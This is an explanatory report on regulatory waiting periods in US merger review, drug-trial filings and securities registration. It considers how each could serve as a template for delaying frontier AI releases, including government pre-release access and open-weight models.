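# Premerger, securities and drug-trial waiting periods as templates for delaying AI releases

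## What is a waiting period, and how does it differ from a license?

A waiting period is the fixed time between the day a company tells a government agency what it plans to do and the day it may do it. Several US laws impose one. Two companies that plan a large merger must report the deal and wait 30 days. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must send its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and also wait 30 days. A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement, which by default takes effect after 20 days. Each filing is a notification. The default at expiry is what the law allows if the period ends without agency action. Under all three laws, the company may then go ahead.

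Unlike a waiting period, a license, or approval requirement, bars the company from acting until the agency approves, so an agency that never answers has in effect refused.

The distinction matters for AI because a White House executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before developers release them to other partners. Bills in Congress, including the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would make early access compulsory. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, the Senate bill would give the National Security Agency at least 21 days with a model before it goes on the market, but no power to approve or refuse it.

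### Five kinds of rule

Governments have milder and harsher tools than the waiting period. From the mildest to the strictest:

- Publication at the time of release. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI laws, makes a developer post a report on a new frontier model no later than the moment it deploys the model.
- Notification with no wait. Under the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 52* sets it out, the developer of a general-purpose model that crosses a threshold of computing power or capability has two weeks to tell the Commission.
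- Notification plus a waiting period. Section 18a of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* forbids a large acquisition until both sides have filed and the waiting period has expired.
- A waiting period with an agency veto. The drug-trial rules in the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), part of the online edition of federal regulations, let a trial begin 30 days after filing unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that stops a proposed or running trial.
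- Approval. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has approved it.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a model, but it imposes no waiting period. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their own assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. No official reviews the report beforehand, so a developer could publish it and release the model at the same time. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for this approach, in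 which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is blunter about the limits of these laws. It notes that New York's law goes further than California's by prohibiting releases that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that the developer writes the protocol and decides what "reasonable" means, and that neither law lets anyone block a release.

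The European notice comes closer to advance warning. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from the day the model meets the threshold or the day it becomes known that it will, so the Commission can receive the notice while the model is still in training. The developer may argue in the same filing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can designate models as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. This process determines which duties apply to a model. Article 52 does not tie the notice to the release date or stop a developer from releasing the model before the Commission has read the filing.

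### Two questions that sort them

These rules are better understood by asking what happens if the agency does not respond, and who has to go to court, than by relying on their names.

| Kind of rule | If the agency does nothing | Who has to go to court |
|---|---|---|
| Publication at release | The release goes ahead | The state, afterwards, to collect penalties |
| Notification, no wait | The release goes ahead | Nobody, as far as the release is concerned |
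| Notification plus waiting period | The company may act when the time runs out | The agency, to stop the act |
| Waiting period with veto | The company may act when the time runs out | The company, to overturn the veto |
| Approval | The company may not act | The company, to overturn a refusal |

ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, distinguishes a negative model, in which officials' silence on a request counts as refusal, from a positive model, in which the request counts as granted unless officials refuse it in time. Most legal systems use both, and the word "approval" in a statute does not tell you which one applies. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Failure to act on application as approval*, an application counts as approved if the responsible official has not decided it within 60 days. This is formally an approval scheme, but to the applicant it looks much more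 like a waiting period during which the official can veto the application.

A default at expiry protects a company only to the extent that the company can predict when the period will expire. Under the Arizona text, the 60 days do not start until the official has received every amendment and all the additional information he or she requires, so an official who wants more time can ask for more documents. The merger statute is firmer because its clock starts even on an incomplete filing, as long as the company explains what is missing and why.

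If an agency does not act during a waiting period, the company may start, but the agency has not endorsed the plan and can still intervene later. Under the U.S. Code, an agency's failure to act on a merger during the waiting period does not bar a later suit against the same merger. The FDA can likewise put a trial on hold after it has begun.

The effect of an agency's silence can also change partway through the process. A drug trial may begin if 30 days pass without a clinical hold. Once the FDA imposes a hold, the company may not proceed until the FDA lifts it. Under the eCFR text, the FDA has 30 days to answer a company that has responded in full to its objections, but the company must keep waiting even if the FDA misses that deadline. A waiting period therefore requires both a deadline for the agency and a legal rule that the company may act when the agency misses it. The same regulations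 also contain a plain approval rule, under which a trial that dispenses with patients' informed consent needs the FDA's written authorization before it starts, however long the company has waited.

A lack of evidence makes it harder for the government to block a merger, because it has to persuade a judge, but can be enough for the FDA to stop a drug trial. To stop a merger, the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department has to bring a case and ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction. If the judge refuses, the deal can close. The FDA can act without a judge. Its staff can impose a clinical hold by telephone and send the written explanation up to 30 days later, and a company that disagrees starts by asking the FDA to reconsider. One of the grounds for a hold is that the filing does not contain enough information to assess the risks.

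The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* records a comment arguing that the agency should impose holds immediately only where trial subjects' safety and rights were at stake, and otherwise only after the company had used up its appeals. The agency replied that its procedures suited a process that "gives reviewers little time" to decide. Any short waiting period raises the same problem. Thirty days may be enough for a reviewer to find a serious concern, but proving it in litigation takes longer, so an agency with a short waiting period and no veto will usually need some way to get more time.

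A waiting period also needs a separate law for the agency to enforce. The premerger statute gives regulators time to determine whether a merger would violate other provisions, chiefly section 18 of the same title, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The premerger statute itself makes no merger illegal. If Congress created a waiting period without such a prohibition, the agency would have time and information but could only try persuasion or look for another power that happened to apply.

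The FDA's 30-day wait applies only to drug trials. Regulations forbid a company to commercially distribute or test-market a drug that is still under investigation, and selling it to the public requires approval. People often cite the FDA as a model for AI without saying which of these stages, or which other part of its work, they mean. Putting an AI model on general release looks more like selling a drug than like testing one on consenting volunteers. A waiting period for AI releases can still borrow from the trial stage, but US drug law requires a license at the stage that most resembles a release.

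### What the wait is for

A waiting period lets the government review a plan while it is still easy to stop. If a court blocks a merger before it closes, the two companies carry on as before, whereas breaking up the merged firm two years later means dividing staff, factories and customers that have since been combined. Timing matters even more in a drug trial, because stopping it before the first dose means that no participant is exposed to the drug.

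A waiting period delays everyone who files, including the many whose plans are harmless. Lawmakers limit this burden by exempting whole classes of cases, such as ordinary purchases of goods in merger law, and by letting the agency end the wait early, which is called early termination. The merger agencies have that power, and the FDA can tell a company it may start its trial before the 30 days are up.

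Approval is harder to set up, because someone has to decide in advance what approval requires. *Certified Safe* (2024) sketches an approval system for AI, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. A developer planning to train a model above some threshold of computing power would need the regulator's authorization to begin. During training, the developer and regulator would draw up a list of requirements for legal release, with an experiment to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments and could release the model only if the results met the requirements. *Certified Safe* acknowledges weak points in the proposal, including the difficulty of writing a list specific and complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready, and of designing experiments that reliably show it.

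Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* is more doubtful about licensing. It warns that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear standards, which could take years to establish, and that it might burden smaller developers most and concentrate the market. It adds that many of these worries also apply to registration, disclosure and auditing. They apply to a waiting period too, since someone competent still has to examine the model before the period ends. But a waiting period can begin before anyone has agreed on what a safe model is, which is probably its main attraction for a technology this unsettled.

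A waiting period adds little when a license is already required. This is presumably why the merger statute exempts certain bank acquisitions that need a banking regulator's approval.

### Hosted models and open weights

How easy it is to stop an AI release depends on the form the release takes. Release means making a model available outside its developer, usually as a hosted model or an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, the developer lets anyone download the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run and modify the model.

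SB 53's definition of "deploy" covers both forms because it includes making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It excludes access whose main purpose is developing or evaluating the model. Any waiting-period rule would need a similar exception, because otherwise giving a model to outside testers would count as releasing it.

A developer that discovers a problem with a hosted model after release can add a filter, cut off a user or withdraw the model. A user who has already obtained working attack code keeps it, but the model stops producing more. If the developer has published the weights, it can't take these steps for copies on other people's machines. The owners of those copies can remove the safeguards and pass them on, even if the developer takes down the original download page.

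In 2024, *Recommendations* from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, argued that restrictions on a capability work best before it appears in an open-weight model, because afterward it may be impossible to remove fully from circulation. NTIA did not think the evidence at the time justified any restrictions and recommended monitoring instead. It suggested tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its arrival in an open-weight one. A government that watches hosted models closely gets some warning of what people will later be able to download.

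NTIA also listed the restrictions it wanted to keep available, from licensing before release to a complete ban on public distribution, including hosted access. A milder option would restrict sharing of the weights but let the public use the model through a hosted service. A waiting period could work the same way, delaying only the release of the weights while allowing hosted access from the first day.

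## How does US merger review delay a deal without approving it?

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (HSR Act) created the premerger waiting period, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department (DOJ) run together. Companies report around 2,000 deals a year. The agencies investigate a few dozen of them in depth and try to stop or change fewer than that. The companies in the remaining deals wait until the period ends and then close without the agencies' approval.

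### Mergers before 1976

Before the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, federal law prohibited mergers that might substantially lessen competition but did not require companies to report them in advance. Senator Philip Hart, one of the act's sponsors, complained in 1975 that officials learned of pending deals from the press, as the economist Thomas Wollmann recounts in *How to Get Away with Merger*. The agencies might therefore miss a deal that the *Wall Street Journal* did not report.

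El Paso Natural Gas was the example that dominated the debate in Congress. It was the only company supplying gas to customers in California, and it bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which wanted to sell its surplus gas there. DOJ sued. After seven years the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give the company up "without delay", but the divestiture took another ten years. William Baer (1996), who ran the FTC's Bureau of Competition, told this story in a speech for the act's 20th anniversary and repeated an estimate that El Paso made $10 million for every year it kept the pipeline company. *United States of America v. El Paso Natural Gas Company* (1972), a late ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, lists some of the court proceedings that prolonged the case. The Supreme Court set aside a settlement, required complete divestiture and sent the case back. A court in Utah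 then issued a new decree, which also went to the Supreme Court.

Buyers had good reason to close quickly and prolong the litigation, because they kept the profits in the meantime. Congress found that a case against a completed merger took five to six years on average. By then there was often no separate business left to restore. Baer cites a study in which the economist Kenneth Elzinga judged the remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90% of the cases he examined. Only four cases turned out well, and in three of those the government had stopped the merger before it closed.

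The agencies could have avoided this by asking a judge for a preliminary injunction, which puts a deal on hold while the case proceeds. But of the 167 mergers the government challenged from 1956 to 1971, it sought an injunction against only 50. Baer infers from this that the agencies detected close to 70% of the problem mergers too late. That may be an overestimate, since the government could have had other reasons for not seeking one, such as weak evidence.

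In 1969 the FTC started its own premerger notification program, but it had no authority to make companies wait. They could file and then close the deal before staff finished reviewing it, and they had no reason to hurry with information that might be used to stop them. According to Baer, the program proved inadequate. He was defending his own agency's powers, but the episode is still fairly direct evidence that notice without a waiting period did not work for mergers.

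### The clock in the statute

A deal's size decides whether the companies have to file. The thresholds change each year with gross national product, and the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* gives the figures for 2026. If the buyer would end up with more than $535.5 million of the other company's shares and assets, the deal is reportable however small the parties are. Between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, it is reportable only if one side has at least $267.8 million in annual sales or assets and the other at least $26.8 million. For a small target outside manufacturing, only assets count. At $133.9 million or less, the companies need not file. The law also exempts some larger purchases, such as when an investor buys up to 10% of a company's voting shares and does not intend to influence it.

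Both companies file, and the buyer's side owes a fee. The fee ranges from $35,000 for the smallest reportable deals to $2.46 million for deals worth $5.869 billion or more, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

The waiting period begins when the FTC and DOJ have received filings from both sides. It lasts 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers cash directly to a company's shareholders. In a tender offer, the buyer's filing alone starts the period, so a target that opposes the takeover cannot delay the start by filing late. If the last day falls on a weekend or public holiday, the period runs to the end of the next working day. Both agencies read the filings, but by agreement only one investigates each deal.

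Before the first waiting period ends, the investigating agency may issue a second request, a demand for more documents and data. The companies must then comply and wait up to 30 more days, or 10 for a cash tender offer, before closing. The statute sets no limit on how long compliance may take. The standard is substantial compliance, and the U.S. Code lets a company that cannot produce everything hand over what it has and explain the gaps. Each agency must appoint a senior official from outside the case to hear complaints that a request is unduly burdensome or that staff have wrongly called a response incomplete. Only a federal district court can extend the wait beyond the additional 30 days, and an agency that finds a response inadequate can ask the court to extend it until the company complies.

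If the agency does nothing more, the companies may close the deal once the waiting period ends. To stop them, the agency has to sue and win an injunction. The statute requires the court to assign a judge quickly once the agency files its motion, but the motion does not extend the waiting period. If the judge will not rule before the period ends, the agency needs a temporary court order or the companies' promise to hold off. The government can still sue after the companies have waited and closed, even years later.

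A company that closes a deal early or never files owes a civil penalty of up to $53,088 a day, and its officers and directors can be liable too. The maximum normally rises with inflation each year, but it did not change in 2026 because a government shutdown had left officials without price data for October 2025, as the White House budget director Vought explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026). A full year of violation would cost at most about $19.4 million, which is small beside a billion-dollar deal, although a judge can also order other relief. The largest penalty so far for failing to file is $12 million, which the FTC obtained in a proposed settlement with the heart-valve maker Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech over Edwards's purchase of JC Medical from Genesis.

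Companies can also break the rule before a deal closes if the buyer starts running the target during the waiting period, which lawyers call gun jumping. In one recent case, the oil company EP Energy let its buyer and an affiliate take over significant parts of its daily operations before a $1.4 billion sale closed. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million.

Merger filings are confidential. The public cannot obtain them through freedom-of-information requests, and the agencies may disclose them only in legal proceedings or to Congress. Companies therefore have less to fear from handing over pricing plans and internal assessments of their rivals. However, when the agencies grant early termination of the waiting period, they must publish a notice, which reveals any deal the parties had kept quiet. The FTC's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2025) is one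 such notice.

### A deal by the calendar

Suppose two companies agree on an ordinary merger and file on Thursday, March 5, 2026. The FTC sees a problem and issues a second request on the last possible day. The companies then take 17 weeks to comply.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Position of the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, March 5 | Both agencies receive both filings | They must wait |
| Saturday, April 4 | Day 30 falls on a weekend, so the period runs to Monday | They must wait |
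| Monday, April 6 | The FTC issues a second request | Without it, they could have closed on April 7 |
| Monday, August 3 | Both companies complete their responses | They must wait up to 30 more days |
| Wednesday, September 2 | The additional period ends | With no court order against them, they may close on September 3 |

The nominal 30-day wait has become six months. The companies spent most of that time, 17 weeks, producing documents, and the agency's two 30-day review periods took up the rest.

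### How the clock stretches

Companies often lengthen the wait themselves. The buyer may withdraw its filing before the first 30 days end and submit it again within two business days, which the FTC's rules allow once without a new fee. In the example, a buyer that withdrew on April 6 and refiled on April 8 would give the staff until May 8. The extra month may be enough for the staff to satisfy themselves that the deal is harmless, and it burdens the buyer less than a second request would.

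After a second request, the agency usually delays a deal through a timing agreement, in which the company promises in writing not to close for a set time after complying, commonly 60 to 90 days instead of the statutory 30. With a 60-day promise, the example deal could not close until October. Companies sign because staff who are still undecided near the end of the statutory period may recommend a lawsuit to be safe, while extra weeks leave time to negotiate a settlement. The agreement is legally voluntary, but a company that wants the staff's goodwill may feel pressure to sign.

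The law firm Akin tracks how long these reviews take. The agencies' own announcements cover only a fraction of the second-request investigations that close. *Agency Time Report Vol. 5* (2026) counts 16 enforcement actions that the agencies reported in 2025, against an average of more than 52 new second-request investigations a year from fiscal 2021 through fiscal 2024. Akin therefore built a fuller dataset that includes investigations the companies themselves reported as closed. *Agency Time Report Volume 6* (2026) finds that review times fell in 2026, first for the investigations reported by companies and then for those announced by the agencies. DOJ has also said that it has returned to targeted second requests to speed up reviews.

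Baer argued that tying the clock to compliance makes reviews faster. Before 1976, a company under investigation gained by stalling. Under the HSR Act, it cannot complete the merger until it has answered the agency's request, so it has good reason to answer promptly, and the agency gets cooperation that it "rarely" sees after a merger has closed. This argument is convincing about the companies but less reassuring about the agency, because the staff choose how much to ask for, and a very broad request adds months that Congress did not grant. The senior official who hears complaints is a check on this, but works for the same agency.

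### How few deals draw a challenge

The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* covers October 2024 through September 2025. Companies reported 2,006 transactions, of which 1,944 were eligible for a second request. The agencies opened initial investigations into 189 of the eligible transactions (9.7%) and issued 41 second requests (2.1%). Over the past decade, the share of eligible transactions receiving second requests has stayed between 1.6% and 3.0%, even when the number of reported deals more than doubled in a single year.

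The agencies are much more likely to investigate very large deals. Of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion, ten drew an initial investigation and four drew a second request. None of the 195 deals worth between $200 million and $300 million drew a second request.

The agencies count 18 enforcement actions for the year. Two concerned deals that nobody had reported under the act, which leaves 16, or about 0.8% of eligible filings. That percentage is rough because an investigation often starts in one fiscal year and ends in the next. Of the 18 actions, five were lawsuits that were contested when the agencies filed them, and five were settlements. In four others, the companies abandoned their plans before any suit, and in the remaining four, all at DOJ, they restructured the deal after the agency raised concerns. So companies that meet resistance more often negotiate or give up than go to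 court.

A year earlier the FTC had reported 32 enforcement actions on almost the same number of transactions, under the same statute but a different administration. American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026) calculates that the 2025 share was the lowest since 2005. A waiting period gives officials a chance to object, and how often they object depends on who they are and which deals companies are willing to propose.

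The agencies can lose when they sue. In March 2025, the FTC went to court to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. GTCR already owned part of a rival, Biocoat. The judge ruled against the FTC, but the agencies say the suit had prompted the defendants to sell some of Biocoat's coatings business, and that this restored part of the competition.

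The FTC did better against Edwards Lifesciences, which planned to buy JenaValve for $945 million. Both companies were developing a device to treat a potentially fatal heart-valve condition. Edwards had failed to report its purchase of JC Medical, the next closest competitor, which closed one day before it signed the JenaValve deal. After a hearing of several days, the judge granted a preliminary injunction, and the companies abandoned the merger.

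### Early termination and the 2021 letters

For most of the act's history, companies with harmless deals could ask the agencies to end the waiting period early, and the agencies usually agreed. The agencies suspended this practice in February 2021 and did not resume it for four years. The annual report's figures, by fiscal year of filing, show the effect.

| Fiscal year | Transactions reported | Early termination requested | Granted |
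|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,089 | 1,507 | 1,107 |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 1,133 | 861 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 2,124 | 417 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 1,345 | 5 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 780 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 858 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 911 | 265 |

The agencies resumed early termination in February 2025. That May, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress that the commission did not want to be "even a speed bump" for deals without competition problems, according to American Action Forum. The agencies granted 29% of requests in fiscal 2025, compared with 73% to 81% in normal years. The rate was low partly because the fiscal year began four months before early termination resumed.

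The suspension delayed thousands of companies by up to a few weeks each, but no longer, because the law let them close their deals after 30 days whether or not anyone at the agencies had looked at their file. Under a licensing system, a four-year halt in processing applications would have stopped the whole activity.

Filings more than doubled between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2021, and the FTC could not finish reviewing all of them in time. In August 2021 it announced that it would send a form letter to companies whose waiting period was about to end while its investigation was still open. The letter said that the investigation was continuing and that companies closed their deals at their own risk.

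The letters gave the government no new legal power, because the act had always preserved its right to sue later. They did remind buyers and their lenders of a risk that many had stopped thinking about. An agency short of time can use such letters to try to get some of the effect of a longer wait, by making companies nervous about closing. But the companies could still close without anyone's consent, which is one reason merger review has not become a licensing system.

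### The fight over the form

Thirty days is enough for a review only if the first filing contains what the staff need to know, and the agencies came to think it did not. In October 2024 the FTC published a much longer notification form, the first major overhaul of the form in more than 40 years, according to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026). The new form took effect on February 10, 2025, and required more information about the deal, the ownership of the companies involved and the markets where they compete.

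Skadden's *Federal District Court in Texas Tosses FTC’s 2025 HSR Filing Rules* (2026) reports that the FTC estimated the rules would raise the average time to complete a filing from 37 hours to 105. The agencies received 3,851 filings in fiscal 2025, so at that volume the rules would add about 260,000 hours of work a year, nearly all of it on deals that never draw a second request.

In January 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a local chamber from Longview, Texas, and two other business groups sued the FTC over the form. Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the federal court for eastern Texas struck it down on February 12, 2026. Congress had authorized the FTC to require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal may break the antitrust laws. The judge held that the FTC had exceeded this authority because it had not shown that the form's benefits reasonably outweighed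 its "significant and widespread costs" (opinion quoted in Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The appeals court refused to suspend the ruling while it considers the FTC's appeal, so the old form is back in force, though companies may use the new one. The agencies maintain that a form designed almost 50 years ago is insufficient for modern mergers. In March 2026 they asked the public how to improve the 2025 version, and the FTC is considering a new rule regardless of how the appeal ends.

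A longer form is more expensive for every company that files, but a shorter one leaves staff to guess which deals deserve a second request. A wrong guess can delay a harmless merger for months or let a harmful one through. The old form's defenders can point out that the agencies used it for decades and still found several dozen deals a year to investigate, but that doesn't show how many they missed.

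### Deals that nobody has to report

Some evidence on missed deals comes from a change in the law at the end of 2000, when Congress sharply raised the reporting threshold to $50 million, effective in 2001. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) studied the newly exempt mergers. These were still illegal if they harmed competition, but the agencies no longer received advance notice of them.

Wollmann compared mergers between competitors with mergers between companies in different industries. The economy and the stock market should affect both groups, whereas antitrust review mainly threatens deals between competitors. After 2001, investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while newly exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply relative to the others. Wollmann attributes practically all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. According to the American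 Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), the exemption concentrated more than $50 billion of US output over the following ten years.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that the threshold affected merger activity but objected that this did not show harm to competition. Two small rivals may merge to become more efficient, and a higher threshold may have spared them a pointless expense. The objection is fair because the 2019 study counted mergers and did not measure prices or quality.

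Wollmann's later work on dialysis clinics compares purchases that had to be reported with purchases that were exempt. Patients need treatment several times a week and choose clinics nearby, so a merger of two clinics worth a few million dollars each can create a local monopoly. From 1996 to 2017, about 4,000 clinics changed owners, and only about half of the changes were reportable. When a reportable purchase would have created a very concentrated local market, the FTC forced a divestiture in close to 90% of cases. The rate for exempt purchases was near zero, even when the result was a monopoly.

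After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rates fell by 2 percentage points, from 86%, and their hospitalization rates rose by 4 points, from 64%. Medicare sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality, and a clinic without a rival has less reason to keep quality up. Using an economic model, Wollmann estimated that making every purchase reportable would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million.

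That cost excludes what the companies would have spent. Even at today's minimum fee of $35,000 for each of roughly 2,000 exempt clinics, fees would add only $70 million, so legal bills would have to be enormous to reverse the result. But dialysis is an unusually clear case because its markets are very local and lives are at stake, and the ratio could be much less favorable in another industry. The finding on enforcement seems more likely to apply to other industries. The same prohibition covered all of these purchases, but the FTC hardly ever enforced it against those it wasn't notified of.

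Companies can also stay outside the rule by changing the form of a deal. The chip maker NVIDIA took a nonexclusive license to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and agreed to hire its key employees. Because NVIDIA did not buy Groq's shares or assets, the two companies apparently made no HSR filing. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NVIDIA suggesting that this was unlawful avoidance, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). Under the FTC's rules, officials must disregard a structure that companies adopt to avoid a filing and look at the substance of the deal instead. That purpose is hard to prove when a license and job offers also make business sense.

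### Can delay alone kill a deal?

Merger lawyers have long complained that an agency can defeat a deal by taking its time. A merger agreement usually sets a date after which either side may walk away, and the lenders' commitments expire too. Meanwhile, the target's employees look for other jobs and its customers put off orders. If an investigation takes a year and the contract allowed ten months, the buyer has to renegotiate or drop the deal, even though no judge has considered whether it was legal.

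Baer's own example is a 1995 deal in which Questar, the only company carrying natural gas to Salt Lake City, planned to buy half of Kern River, its one possible competitor there. The FTC investigated, found evidence that the threat of competition was already lowering prices, and authorized a suit. The companies abandoned the deal rather than defend it. Baer considered this a better outcome than El Paso because it took months instead of 17 years, and he called an abandoned deal "as good as a permanent injunction". But the government has to prove its case to get a permanent injunction. On the evidence Baer describes, the FTC would probably have done so. Other companies may have abandoned deals when the government's case was weaker, because their financing would have run out before a trial ended.

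The agencies can reply that about 98% of eligible deals never draw a second request, and that companies can shorten a review by producing their documents faster. They can also cite the low number of abandoned deals, four in fiscal 2025, but they try to count only deals that companies dropped because scrutiny had revealed competitive concerns. They leave out deals abandoned during an investigation for unrelated reasons. A harmless merger that collapsed because its financing ran out would probably be left out, so the annual report cannot show how often delay alone ends a deal.

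## Why does the 20-day securities clock almost never run out?

Like merger law, the Securities Act of 1933 lets a company proceed without anyone's consent after a fixed period, in this case 20 days. Most companies that sell shares to the public give up that right on the front page of their filing and wait for the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to let them go ahead.

### The 20 days in the statute

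A registration statement describes a company's business, finances and risks, and the securities it wants to sell. The part that goes to investors is called the prospectus. In general, a company may not offer securities to the public before it files the statement, and may not sell them before the statement takes effect. Under Section 8(a) of the act, the statement takes effect on the 20th day after filing, or on any earlier date the SEC chooses.

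The pause was meant mainly to give investors time to read before they bought. The test for shortening it reflects that purpose, since the SEC has to consider how much information the public already has about the company and how easily people can understand the securities, along with the public interest and the protection of investors. A familiar company selling ordinary shares therefore needs a shorter pause than an unknown one selling something complicated. Congress did not permit offering activities during the waiting period until 1954, according to the legislative notes that CustomsMobile reproduces. Since then, companies have been able to market their shares during the wait as long as they do not complete any sales.

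The SEC checks whether a company has told investors what they need to know, not whether the shares are worth buying. Beta Technologies, which makes electric aircraft, lost $183 million in the first half of 2025 on less than $20 million of revenue, according to Insurance Journal's *Shutdown Stalemate Brings IPO Holdouts Off the Sidelines* (2025). It could still offer shares to the public because it had disclosed the losses.

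If a registration statement looks materially incomplete or inaccurate on its face, the SEC can issue a refusal order, which keeps the statement from taking effect until the company corrects it. The SEC has very little time to do this, because it must notify the company within ten days of the filing, offer a hearing within ten days of the notice, and issue the order before the statement takes effect. For a statement filed on March 2, the last day for notice is March 12, and a hearing ten days later would fall on March 22, the day the statement takes effect.

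A stop order has no such deadline. The SEC can issue one whenever it finds that a registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits a required one, although it must first offer a hearing within 15 days of notifying the company. The order suspends the registration, so the company has to stop selling. To decide whether to issue one, the SEC can open an examination, demand the company's books and question people under oath. Obstructing the examination is also grounds for the order. The U.S. Code also prohibits offering the securities before the effective date while a public examination or proceeding is under way, so the SEC can halt a company's marketing before it has proved anything.

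The clock also restarts if a company amends its statement before the effective date, because the law then treats the whole statement as filed on the day of the change, unless the SEC consents to the amendment. Without that consent, a company that filed on March 2 and corrected a figure on March 17 would have to wait until April 6. A company that keeps rewriting its prospectus while answering the SEC's questions may never reach day 20.

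### How companies hand over the deadline

Companies avoid counting and recounting the 20 days by including a delaying amendment, a standard paragraph that the SEC's Rule 473 provides for. Despite the name, it normally appears on the front page of the original filing. It postpones the effective date until either the company files a further amendment that starts a 20-day period or the SEC sets a date. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Reverses Prohibition on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* notes that the vast majority of companies choose an indefinite delay and ask the SEC for a date.

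SEC staff then decide whether to review the filing. They almost always review filings for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. They send the company a comment letter with questions and requests for changes, which might ask it to explain how it counts its customers or to describe a lawsuit more fully. The company replies in writing and amends the prospectus, and the staff either send another letter or say they have no further comments.

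The SEC staff typically sends its first comment letter on an IPO about four weeks after the company submits its papers. By then the 20 days would have run out, and the ten-day deadline for starting a refusal would have long passed. Later letters come faster, but companies commonly go through two to four rounds, which take two or three months in all. Congress set the schedule for spotting obvious defects, and the SEC's review is now much too thorough to fit within it.

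Much of this exchange takes place before the 20-day period can begin. A company planning an IPO can submit a confidential draft, which does not count as a filing, and work through the staff's comments in private. It has to make the papers public at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of meetings where executives and bankers present the company to large investors.

Once the SEC's staff have finished their review, the company and its lead underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, ask for acceleration. It is called that because the SEC can shorten the 20 days, though by then the company has usually waited much longer. Under Rule 461, set out in eCFR's *Acceleration of effective date*, the request names the desired date and can name an hour. The SEC's general policy is to grant requests as soon as possible after the company has made any necessary changes. It may refuse if, for example,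 the prospectus is hard to read, an underwriter is short of capital, or the SEC is investigating the company.

The five commissioners rarely handle these requests because they have delegated the power to staff. Until September 2025, a staff decision to let a registration take effect was automatically suspended if even one commissioner voted to review it or an aggrieved outsider gave notice that it would seek a review. The SEC ended the automatic suspension in a rule published in the Federal Register (2025), reasoning that a suspension could interrupt an offering after investors had bought shares. The full commission can still intervene case by case.

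### Why companies agree to wait

Pricing is probably the main practical reason. Bankers normally set an IPO's price at the end of the roadshow, the evening before trading starts, when they know how many shares investors want and what they will pay. SEC Rule 430A lets a company add the price after the SEC declares its registration statement effective, but the rule does not cover statements that take effect automatically after 20 days. A company using the automatic route would ordinarily have to choose its price 20 days ahead, and any change would restart the 20 days. Renaissance Capital, which researches IPOs, thought this might work for a biotech company but would be nearly impossible for most others.

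Acceleration also lets the company choose the day its registration statement takes effect. If the market falls sharply the week before a planned offering, the company can ask for a later date. Under the automatic route, the statement takes effect on day 20 whatever the market is doing.

Legal liability gives companies another reason to want the review. Investors can sue over a material misstatement in a registration statement, and the company has almost no defense, even if the error was innocent. Directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. SEC clearance does not protect any of them from a suit, but SEC staff may catch a mistake while the company can still fix it. The auditors, who must consent to the use of their report, may also be reluctant to proceed without the review.

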